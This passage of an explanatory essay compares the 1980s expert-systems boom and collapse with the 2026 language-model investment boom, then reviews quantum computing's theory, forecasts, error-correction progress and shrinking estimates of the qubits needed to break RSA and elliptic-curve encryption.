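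| Researchers rename their projects to get money | Many worked under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" |

Schank was more worried and explained how it might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. When company presidents were disappointed by those groups, they would complain to senior defence officials, and research would lose its funding even if the methods were sound.

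Others on the panel disagreed. John McDermott, XCON's designer, expected disappointed customers to become better informed instead of walking away. Ron Ohlander of DARPA thought government funding would probably increase. Someone in the audience then asked for examples of successful systems other than XCON. McDermott named several but could not say how much money they saved.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made the technical criticism most relevant to the present dispute. He objected to the belief that 30,000 rules, or 50,000 structured descriptions called frames, would suffice if the computers were fast enough. He thought researchers had only weak theories of what knowledge is and how to use it. Schank added that the work would take a long time because of the engineering as well as the missing ideas.

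### The collapse and its causes

The makers of Lisp machines were among the first to suffer. Companies such as Sun sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market, so they could improve their machines faster and charge less. Customers could soon run AI software on ordinary computers, which would have ruined the Lisp machine business even if expert systems had worked perfectly.

Software companies had a different problem, because most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge. A customer who bought an empty shell still had most of the work to do, and customers wanted finished systems for their own industries. They also found that programs meant to replace scarce experts needed specialist staff to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

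DEC could afford these staff. If each cost $100,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total was $5.9 million, well below even the lower estimate of XCON's savings. A manufacturer with an equally complicated product range but a tenth of the orders would have saved only $2.5–4 million. It might still have needed nearly as many staff, because the number of rules depends on the variety of products, not the number sold. Technology that was profitable for DEC could therefore have lost money at most other companies.

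Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, and start-ups with close university ties sold them. The database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Oracle and its competitors later built rule-processing into their products, so part of the expert-systems technology survived in database software.

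The technology also had limits that better management would not have removed. Senator lists brittleness, a lack of common sense, trouble with uncertain information and an inability to learn. He also notes that expert systems often addressed only a small part of a professional's job. If diagnosis takes up 10% of a doctor's day, a perfect diagnostic program saves at most 10% of the doctor's time.

In the mid-1980s Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. The project tested whether far more rules would cure the brittleness of expert systems. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Communications of the ACM reports that Lenat's larger vision did not materialise, partly because a single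 consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. Cyc's failure is much better evidence than the bankruptcies that the method lacked something, though one project can't prove that hand-written knowledge could never have worked.

The winter that followed was long, at least in the United States and Britain. By 2010, books in English mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak of the boom. In South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

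The most important thing expert systems lacked was a way to learn from data instead of from interviews. Early forms of such learning, including backpropagation, already existed when the market collapsed. Researchers had also identified the weakness while investors were still spending heavily. Chandrasekaran criticized it in 1984, so anyone who judged the method by the state of the market would have been misled for several years.

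### Senator's comparison with language models

Senator regards language models as another way of capturing knowledge. He sees in both booms the same excitement about a single method and a need for special hardware. But the booms differ at least as much as they resemble each other.

| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Rules that people wrote by hand | Text, largely from the internet |
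| Can people inspect it? | Yes, rule by rule | Hardly, because it is spread across huge numbers of weights |
| Hardware | Lisp machines, sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories | Chips from some of the world's richest companies, which also fit into ordinary computing |
| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024 |
| Papers at the AAAI conference with the method in the title | 9 in 1982 | 1 in 2022, 264 in 2025 |

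US prices roughly tripled between 1985 and 2024, so after inflation the later investment was about 80 times as large. The two totals probably use different definitions, but not different enough to explain the gap.

For the question of whether AI is missing ideas, the most important difference between expert systems and language models is where their knowledge comes from. Builders of expert systems had to pay for each new piece of knowledge, whereas a language model acquires knowledge of nearly every subject in one long training process. A current model would probably recognise an order for a spare disk drive, although nobody wrote a rule for it. Language models have therefore removed much of the cost and some of the brittleness that ruined expert systems, but the lack of continual learning remains almost unchanged.

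Senator describes three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, in which customers find that the technology cannot meet inflated expectations and research funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. The second is realism, in which the bubble deflates slowly and the technology becomes one component among others. The third is explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He thinks and hopes that language models will follow the second path. He cannot rule out that scaling will lead to AGI, and he worries that companies racing one another could cause a disaster that leads to heavy regulation and an end to funding.

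He assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, and his figures stop in 2025. One of them, from an MIT project, is that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Companies run pilots partly to find out what doesn't work, so that figure would be more informative next to the failure rate for pilots of other new software. The 2026 revenue figures are a better guide to whether customers find the products worth paying for.

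### The money in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue from language models, and both have disclosed or leaked recent figures. Annualised revenue in this table means the latest month or so of sales extended to a full year.

| Measure | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, July–September | $16.96 billion | Company filing; quarterly figures are normally unaudited |
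| Anthropic's operating loss, July–September | $0.57 billion | Company filing; normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of October | $81 billion | Company filing; unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, July–September | $10 billion | Unnamed source; unaudited |
| OpenAI's operating loss, July–September | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source; unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November | About $50 billion | Press report; unaudited |
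| Capital spending by four large US technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Companies' plans |

Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market listing documents, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Its revenue for 2025 was only $4.59 billion. Quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% in the spring to 47% in the summer, though at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

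OpenAI's revenue is less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one anonymous source and warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, while another report had put it at $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) supports the lower figure, reporting that annualised revenue was unchanged two months later. It also reports that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

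OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to its audited accounts. OpenAI has not published the accounts, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them.

The estimate of capital spending comes from Sterling's *Bubble or Boom?* (2026). Most of that money is for data centres and the chips inside them. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that the total had passed $740 billion by December.

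Business customers are spending much more than they did a year earlier. In September 2026 more than 11,900 of them had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Anthropic also said that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before (a "net revenue retention" of about 900%). Consumers are less willing to pay. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, have a paid subscription, according to figures given to investors and cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

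None of these numbers measures the customers' profits. A company that multiplies its spending by nine presumably expects a return, but it may be experimenting or trying to keep up with competitors. DEC could compare XCON with the manual checking it replaced, but a model that thousands of employees use for many small tasks is harder to value.

### Is there an investment bubble?

The best argument for a bubble is that demand is real but may not bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of what companies are building. If the $740 billion of equipment and buildings lasts six years on average, the spending of 2026 alone adds about $123 billion a year in costs, before electricity and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, and only part of that goes to the owners of data centres. The owners have other customers and use AI in their own products, so the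 shortfall is smaller than this comparison suggests. But they also invested large sums in earlier years and plan to keep spending.

Investors have priced AI companies on the assumption of years of further growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that, to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) of 40–50%. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November. If the required revenue rises in proportion, Anthropic needs roughly $630–820 billion in 2030, eight to ten times its annualised revenue in October. It has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, almost all on computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). That is about eleven years of revenue at the October rate.

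Some of the money invested in AI companies also returns to the investors as sales. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both sell it computing power. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker records $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything. Rising share prices then make the next investment easier. When confidence falls, the same financial ties spread the losses. In China, the STAR 50 index of technology companies had fallen about 40% from its midyear peak by late October.

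The best reply starts with Anthropic's cash. Most of its reported net loss of $104 billion over nine months came from notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before it went public. Sacra puts Anthropic's operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the nine months. Without about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion over the summer instead of a loss.

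Supporters also argue that customers are using the new capacity. Nicholas Mersch of Purpose Investments made this point in March and contrasted it with the internet boom of the late 1990s, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Sterling reports that some AI hardware is sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, not buyers. Jim Masturzo, an investment manager quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026), calls the valuations "stretched" but does not conclude that a bubble is about to burst.

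The reply works well against the claim that demand is an illusion. Demand for expert systems was weakening in their last years, when many customers found the products too expensive to maintain. The reply works less well against the claim that investors have paid too much. Goldman Sachs analysts expect Anthropic to need until 2030 to reach positive free cash flow over a full year. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending, so this forecast is compatible with Sacra's positive figure. OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the summer, even on its own adjusted measure. It regained customers partly by cutting prices, which is good for users but makes it harder for the industry to recover its investment. Share prices could therefore well fall sharply while the use of AI continues to grow.

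### What a bust would imply about missing ideas

A crash would be weak evidence about how many ideas AGI still needs, because higher interest rates or delays in building power stations could cause one on their own.

A crash alone should change someone's mind only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that many ideas are missing and that few are, and expects a crash with a probability of 60% in the first case and 40% in the second. After a crash, the probability that many ideas are missing rises from 50% to 60%. The cause of the crash could matter much more. Suppose customers cancel their contracts because the systems keep failing at ordinary work, and the person had given this a probability of 30% if many ideas were missing but only 5% if few were. The probability that many are missing then rises from 50% to 86%. Even this kind of crash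 would not show how many ideas are missing, since a single idea might fix the unreliability.

High share prices are equally poor evidence that artificial general intelligence needs few new ideas. In the 1980s, investors were putting about $1 billion a year into expert systems, even though these systems could not learn and lacked common sense.

A bust could still change how quickly researchers find whatever is missing. With less money, developers would have to delay testing new ideas at full scale. But a boom can draw researchers away from unfashionable questions. Schank complained in 1984 that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard problems because applications paid better. After the collapse, more AI researchers turned to machine learning, hoping computers could acquire the knowledge engineers had been writing by hand.

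## Quantum computing's promises and results since 1994

By 1996 theorists had shown that a large quantum computer was possible in principle and had found an important use for it, but nobody could make parts accurate enough to build one. Expert systems, by contrast, sold well while their method still had basic gaps. In the three decades since 1996, most forecasters have underestimated how long it would take to engineer a large quantum computer, though some recent sceptics have overestimated it.

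### Qubits, interference and noise

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum equivalent, can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 described by two numbers, *a* and *b*, called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², and destroys the superposition. Fully describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than the known universe has particles. But measuring all 300 gives only 300 ordinary bits, so a quantum computer cannot simply try every answer and read off the right one.

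A quantum computer's advantage comes from interference. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. One basic operation turns 0 into a superposition of 0 and 1 with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and turns 1 into one with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. If a qubit starts as 0 and goes through this operation twice, the two routes to 1 cancel, leaving an amplitude of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for 1 and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for 0. A useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel, and researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem.

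Engineers make qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions (electrically charged atoms) or neutral atoms that lasers hold in place. Heat, vibration and stray fields disturb all of them. In the best machines of 2025, an operation on two qubits failed roughly once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 operations does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Breaking a widely used code takes millions or billions of operations.

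### Shor's factoring algorithm

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers efficiently. RSA, a common encryption method, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard for an ordinary computer. The usual version, RSA-2048, uses a product of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

To factor a number *N*, the algorithm picks a smaller number *g* and uses the remainders left when *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on are divided by *N*. With *N* = 15 and *g* = 7, the remainders repeat in the cycle 7, 4, 13, 1, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period, 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. This works because, if *r* is the period, *g*ʳ − 1 is a multiple of *N*. It also equals (*g*^(*r*/2) − 1)(*g*^(*r*/2) + 1), so the factors of *N* are usually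 split between the two brackets. If they aren't, or if the period is odd, the algorithm tries another *g*.

Finding the period is the difficult part, because the period for a 617-digit number is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents into superposition and calculates their remainders together. It then makes the amplitudes interfere so that a measurement is likely to give a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period. A related algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys and protects Bitcoin and much web traffic.

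### Error correction and the threshold theorem

*What is quantum error correction* (Naru News, 2026) recounts that many physicists expected errors to ruin any long quantum calculation. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by copying it and taking a majority vote, but nobody can copy a qubit in an unknown state, and measuring it destroys the information.

Shor published a way round both problems in 1995. A simplified version spreads one qubit over three, so that *a* is the amplitude of 000 and *b* is the amplitude of 111. The computer then checks whether the first and second qubits agree and whether the second and third agree, without measuring any of them individually. If the first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees, the first qubit has flipped, and the computer can flip it back. The checks reveal nothing about *a* or *b*, so the superposition survives.

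If each qubit flips with probability *p*, this code fails when two or three of them flip, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p* = 1% the failure rate is 0.03%, but with *p* = 60% it is 65%, which is worse than leaving the qubit unprotected. The code helps when *p* is below 50%, a threshold that assumes perfect checks. Real checks are themselves noisy operations, and a real code must also handle errors that change the sign of *b*. Shor's full code used nine qubits to protect one. It can also handle small drifts, because each check turns a drift into either a complete error or no error.

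The crossover point is called the threshold. In 1996 Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or were among those who proved that if every component's error rate is below some fixed value, a quantum computer can run calculations of any length as reliably as its users like. This result is called the threshold theorem. The number of extra qubits and operations grows slowly with the length of the calculation. Preskill's *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) lists this proof and Shor's results as the foundations of the field.

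The theorem's threshold was hard to reach at first. On a chip where each qubit can interact only with its neighbours, early schemes needed error rates of 1 in 100,000 or less, according to *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010). Alexei Kitaev's surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid, raised the threshold to about 0.75%, making the hardware requirement hundreds of times less strict. Later simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between 0.5% and 1.1%, depending on the assumptions.

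A logical qubit is one reliable unit of quantum information built from many error-prone physical qubits. In the surface code, its size depends on a number called the distance, *d*. It needs 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, and its error rate is proportional to (*p*/*p*ₜ)^((*d*+1)/2), where *p* is the physical error rate and *p*ₜ is the threshold. Adding 2 to the distance halves the logical error rate if the physical error rate is half the threshold, and cuts it tenfold if the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold. Long calculations need logical error rates of around one in a trillion or lower, so machines with mediocre parts need thousands of physical qubits for each logical one. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) gives a figure of about 3,000 for parts that fail once in 1,000 operations.

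### Forecasts and outcomes

In the early 2000s ARDA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, asked leading quantum researchers to write a roadmap. Their goal for 2012 was a machine of about 50 physical qubits that could perform every operation needed for fault tolerance on several logical qubits. A fault-tolerant quantum computer corrects its own errors fast enough to run long calculations. In 2007 D-Wave, a Canadian company, demonstrated a 16-qubit machine and planned to reach 1,024 qubits by the end of 2008. In 2017 Google researchers argued in *Nature* that early quantum devices could bring commercial returns within five years.

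A committee of the US National Academies wrote in *Quantum Computing: Progress and Prospects* (2019) that it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to build, within a decade, a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 encryption. In 2020 Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated trends in the number and accuracy of qubits and estimated a less than 5% chance of such a machine before 2039.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast or goal | Outcome by late 2026 |
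|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–04 | Researchers, for the US government | Several logical qubits running every fault-tolerant operation by 2012 | Missed by more than a decade |
| 2007 | D-Wave | 1,024 qubits by the end of 2008 | Passed 1,000 in 2015, in a special-purpose machine that cannot run Shor's algorithm |
| 2017 | Google | Beat ordinary computers at an artificial task by the end of 2017 | Claimed in 2019 |
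| 2017 | Google researchers | Commercial returns within five years | Missed |
| 2019 | National Academies | RSA-2048 safe for about a decade | Undecided |
| 2020 | Sevilla and Riedel | Less than a 5% chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039 | Undecided |
| 2020 | IBM | A chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023 | Met |
| Early 2020s | Sabine Hossenfelder, physicist and commentator | Quantum hype would fade by 2024 | Wrong |
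| By 2026 | IBM | Beat ordinary computers in some special cases during 2026 | IBM claimed success in July |

Researchers, companies and the press all contributed to the optimism. Academic experts with no product to sell set the 2012 goal, but they set it in a roadmap, which describes what its writers hope to achieve and is usually more ambitious than a forecast. Companies set the commercial dates that were missed. IBM did deliver its 1,121 qubits on time, but a company can add physical qubits without making them accurate enough to be useful. *Prediction Track Record Timeline*, a website that collects such forecasts, claims that nearly all those whose deadlines have passed were wrong or disputed. IBM's chip is an exception, and such collections tend to favour bold predictions over modest ones.

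Press coverage and social media have added further errors. In *Before we start on quantum* (2026) and neighbouring blog posts, Aaronson describes a paper of early 2026 that claimed to break RSA-2048 with 5,000 physical qubits. Its method first required an ordinary computer to calculate an exponentially long list of remainders, which would take more time than any quantum computer could save. Many minor news sites repeated the claim, while reputable science outlets ignored it. In November 2025 Aaronson called it a "live possibility" that someone would run Shor's algorithm on a fault-tolerant machine before the next US presidential election. Even factoring 15 would have counted for him, but investors spread the remark as support for IonQ, a quantum computing company he had not been discussing.

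Aaronson sees almost no overlap between the companies working on the real technical problems and those that have focused on stock-market listings and sales to governments. If he is right, an average of all company forecasts is a poor measure of what the best laboratories can do.

Of the two undecided forecasts, the National Academies committee's is harder to check because it was a judgement, and outsiders cannot trace exactly which assumption would make it fail. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated hardware trends, so their date would be too late if researchers found ways to break RSA with a much smaller machine, as happened in 2025 and 2026.

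### The sceptics' arguments

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in *The Case Against Quantum Computing* (2018) that nobody could ever control a useful machine, because 1,000 qubits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ amplitudes, or roughly 10³⁰⁰, and each can vary continuously. But engineers don't set each amplitude separately. They act on one or two qubits at a time, and error-correction checks catch small deviations before they build up. Describing 1,000 coins whose tosses may influence one another also takes about 10³⁰⁰ probabilities, but people can toss the coins without controlling each probability. The number of amplitudes is therefore not an obstacle in itself. Dyakonov's better point was that the threshold theorem relies on idealised assumptions about noise, which only experiments could test.

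The mathematician Gil Kalai has developed that objection furthest. He argues that noise in real devices will always prevent them from reaching the quality that error correction needs. Correlated errors are one way this could happen. Shor's 1995 result assumed that noise acts independently on each qubit, and a code that survives scattered errors can fail if one event disturbs many neighbouring qubits together. Kalai's objection was a serious scientific one because he predicted that error correction would stop working as machines grew.

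Experiments since 2024 are strong evidence against Kalai's prediction, though none has used a machine large enough to break codes. Aaronson wrote in December 2025 that the voice in his head asking whether Kalai might be right could now "barely be heard". In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Aaronson reports that the computer scientist Leonid Levin told him in April 2026 that quantum computing was still a hoax and that none of the progress of the past 25 years had changed his mind.

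Sankar Das Sarma, a physicist who has worked on quantum computing for years, accepts that it is possible in principle. In *Quantum computing has a hype problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), he objected to companies selling noisy early machines as if useful applications were close. He compared the field to trying to build a smartphone from the vacuum tubes of the early 1900s. A hundred tubes could demonstrate the principle, but the integrated circuit had not yet been invented. His comparison implies that adding more of the same parts might not be enough, and the search for better codes and qubits partly supports this view.

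The sceptical argument that has weakened least is the shortage of applications. Aaronson's two main applications are breaking codes and simulating quantum physics and chemistry, and he expects modest benefits for optimisation and machine learning later. This list has changed little in 25 years. Researchers have found new quantum algorithms, but they have also found algorithms for ordinary computers that match some of the older quantum ones. Code-breaking will matter less once everyone has changed their encryption, so the long-term commercial case depends largely on simulation. AI may compete with quantum computers at simulation, although Preskill suggests that AI models will need training data from quantum machines and experiments.

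More accurate hardware does not lengthen the list. So a person can believe that engineers will soon build a fault-tolerant quantum computer and still doubt that it will earn back the investment.

Hossenfelder's forecast was about enthusiasm for the field rather than the physics. Investors had put several billion dollars into quantum computing by the end of 2025, and IonQ was worth about $17 billion that November, so her forecast failed whether or not those prices were sensible. Some sceptics point out that the largest number anyone has properly factored with Shor's algorithm is still 15. Aaronson compares this to dismissing the atomic bomb project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a small nuclear explosion. Factoring larger numbers requires long, reliable calculations, so the record can stay at 15 for years while engineers greatly improve the necessary parts.

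### How the machines improved after 2024

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, August 2024) reported the first clear demonstration of a surface-code logical qubit whose error rate fell as the qubit grew. The team compared logical qubits of distance 3, 5 and 7 on superconducting chips. Each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, and the largest logical qubit, built from 101 physical ones, failed in 0.143% of cycles (a cycle is one round of error checks). It preserved its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. An ordinary computer must also interpret the checks as fast as they arrive, and the team's computer did so for up to a million cycles with a smaller logical qubit.

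The experiment also gave some support to Kalai's concern about correlated errors. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once, for reasons the team did not understand. Large bursts had hit Google's earlier chips about every ten seconds, and the team credited a redesign of the superconducting junctions with suppressing them.

A factor of 2.14 is enough to prove the principle, but it makes useful logical qubits very large. If the trend continued, reducing the error rate from 0.143% to one error in a trillion cycles would take another 28 steps. The code distance would then be 63, and each logical qubit would need 7,937 physical qubits.

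In November 2024 Atom Computing and Microsoft reported that they had used neutral atoms to entangle 24 logical qubits, linking them so that their measurement results are correlated in ways ordinary bits cannot match. Live Science's *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record* described these as the most logical qubits entangled so far. A year later, a Harvard-led team combined the main elements of a fault-tolerant machine in one system of 448 neutral atoms. Dolev Bluvstein, the lead author, said in Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) that the architecture was the first to be "conceptually scalable", but that many technical challenges remained before anyone could build a machine with millions of qubits.

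The largest improvement in error rates came from Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions. On 19 October 2026 the company announced that a logical qubit on its Helios machine had failed about five times per million cycles. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 per million for comparable tests on Google's Willow chip. Quantinuum's error rate fell twelvefold each time the company increased the number of data qubits, first from 7 to 19 and then to 37. The largest version used 73 qubits in total, including those that check for errors, according to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* (2026).

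A twelvefold improvement per step greatly reduces the size of the machine required. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). That is 300 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with nearly 8,000 at Google's 2024 rate of improvement. The projection assumes that the improvement seen over two steps will continue for several more, in a machine about 300 times as large.

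These gains came mainly from engineering and required no new principle on the scale of the threshold theorem. Google used the surface code, which dates from the 1990s, and Quantinuum also used a well-known code, but the parts and the ability to control them had improved. Google improved how it made its chips, and Quantinuum used precisely timed laser pulses to recover ions that had slipped out of the states that hold information. Better software also helped. Google's neural network for interpreting the checks produced a factor of 2.14, against 2.04 for its other method.

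### How ideas made code-breaking cheaper

Over the same period, theorists lowered their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break codes. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) had estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) cut that figure by a factor of more than 20. Two papers from March 2026 went further. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gave Google's estimate for elliptic-curve keys, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considered neutral-atom machines.

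| Estimate | Code | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |

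Gidney's reduction is the clearest example of progress through ideas, because he combined three recent ones and assumed the same hardware as in 2019. He assumed a grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours, fail once in 1,000 operations and complete a round of checks every microsecond.

The first idea changes how the arithmetic is done. Researchers had widely assumed that calculating with a 2,048-bit number required at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to use far fewer at any one time, by working with remainders modulo many small primes and keeping only an approximate result. Their method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations that take a lot of computing resources to protect from errors. Gidney reduced the number of gates to 6.5 billion.

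The second idea packs idle logical qubits more densely by adding a further layer of checks. An active logical qubit in Gidney's design takes up 1,352 physical qubits, but one in storage takes up only 430. The third idea, called magic state cultivation, reduces the space needed to prepare special quantum states that the Toffoli gates consume. The total is then simple to work out:

- 1,280 stored logical qubits at 430 each take up 550,400 physical qubits.
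- 131 active ones at 1,352 each take up 177,112.
- An area for carrying out the operations takes up 170,352.

Together they need 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounded up to a million. He saw no way to reduce the number another tenfold without changing his assumptions about the hardware.

Cain and colleagues changed those assumptions. Lasers can move neutral atoms during a calculation, so any two qubits can interact, not just neighbours. This allows codes that protect many logical qubits together. One code in their paper holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, fewer than four physical qubits per logical qubit. TIME (2026) reports that an AI system contributed by deriving an algorithm, which the team spent months verifying.

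But Cain and colleagues assume a round of checks every millisecond, a thousand times slower than in Gidney's design, and existing atomic machines are slower still. The "10,000 qubits" in their title is for breaking elliptic-curve keys, which would take a machine that small years, about a hundred times as long as one with 26,000 qubits. Their smallest machines for RSA-2048, with 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, would also need years. They extrapolated the code's error rate at realistic noise levels because failures there are too rare to simulate. All nine authors are affiliated with Oratomic, a company with an interest in neutral-atom machines, though they publish enough detail for other experts to check their reasoning.

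No machine yet combines the abilities that even the smaller design requires. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atomic qubits in one array but have not computed with them, and have performed accurate operations only on regions of a few hundred qubits. Combining these abilities is an engineering problem, and it is hard to tell from the estimate how long that will take.

### The 2029 deadline and Aaronson's warning

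In the spring of 2026 Google warned that organisations should switch by 2029 to encryption that quantum computers cannot easily break. Aaronson told Semafor that this "would be wise", since effective quantum computers could plausibly exist by then.

He went further on his blog at the end of April, reporting that some of the experts he trusted most on hardware and error correction now thought a code-breaking machine "ought to be possible by around 2029". He added that they might be overoptimistic and that he was no expert on timing, but he told readers to start changing their encryption and said nobody should later claim he had failed to warn them. In November 2025 he had written that anyone nearly certain of a machine able to break 2,048-bit codes within three to five years was overconfident. The two statements are compatible, because a possibility can be worth preparing for without being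 nearly certain.

Some specialists outside quantum computing also revised their advice. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda wrote that he considered the change much more urgent than he had a few months before, partly because of Google's new estimate. The security expert Bruce Schneier supported the 2029 date but did not expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near that year, according to a remark quoted in a comment on his blog (2026). He supported the date because he thinks organisations should always be able to change their encryption quickly.

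Google's deadline is weak evidence about when the machines will arrive. Changing encryption takes years, and an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later, so even a modest chance of a machine in 2029 justifies starting early. In 2025, Gidney likewise backed a US government proposal to phase out vulnerable encryption between 2030 and 2035, although he did not expect large enough machines by 2030. He preferred not to rely on slow progress for security.

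Google's handling of its own results is better evidence that experts take the threat seriously. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their new method and published a cryptographic proof that it works. Aaronson had predicted in December that researchers would eventually stop publishing detailed estimates to avoid helping adversaries. His prediction came partly true within four months, though Google still published the numbers.

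### What nobody had demonstrated by late 2026

One of the largest calculations on logical qubits so far used 70 of them. IBM (2026) reported in July that it and researchers from the University of Chicago had run 2,415 two-qubit operations on these qubits, along with 468 T gates, which are difficult to protect from errors. IBM said that the logical error rates were a tenth of the physical ones, and that leading methods on ordinary computers would take infeasibly long to do the calculation. The task was to sample from a complicated probability distribution. Nobody needed the result, but researchers chose the task because it is hard and they could check for errors.

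Breaking an elliptic-curve key by Google's method would take about 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. In the design by Cain and colleagues, each Toffoli gate uses four to seven of the special states that T gates require. On that basis, the calculation is equivalent to about 360–630 million T gates, roughly a million times as many as IBM ran. The US Department of Energy has set an intermediate target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026) says this target requires about 230 times as many hard operations as IBM had achieved, based on a slightly lower figure of 438 for IBM.

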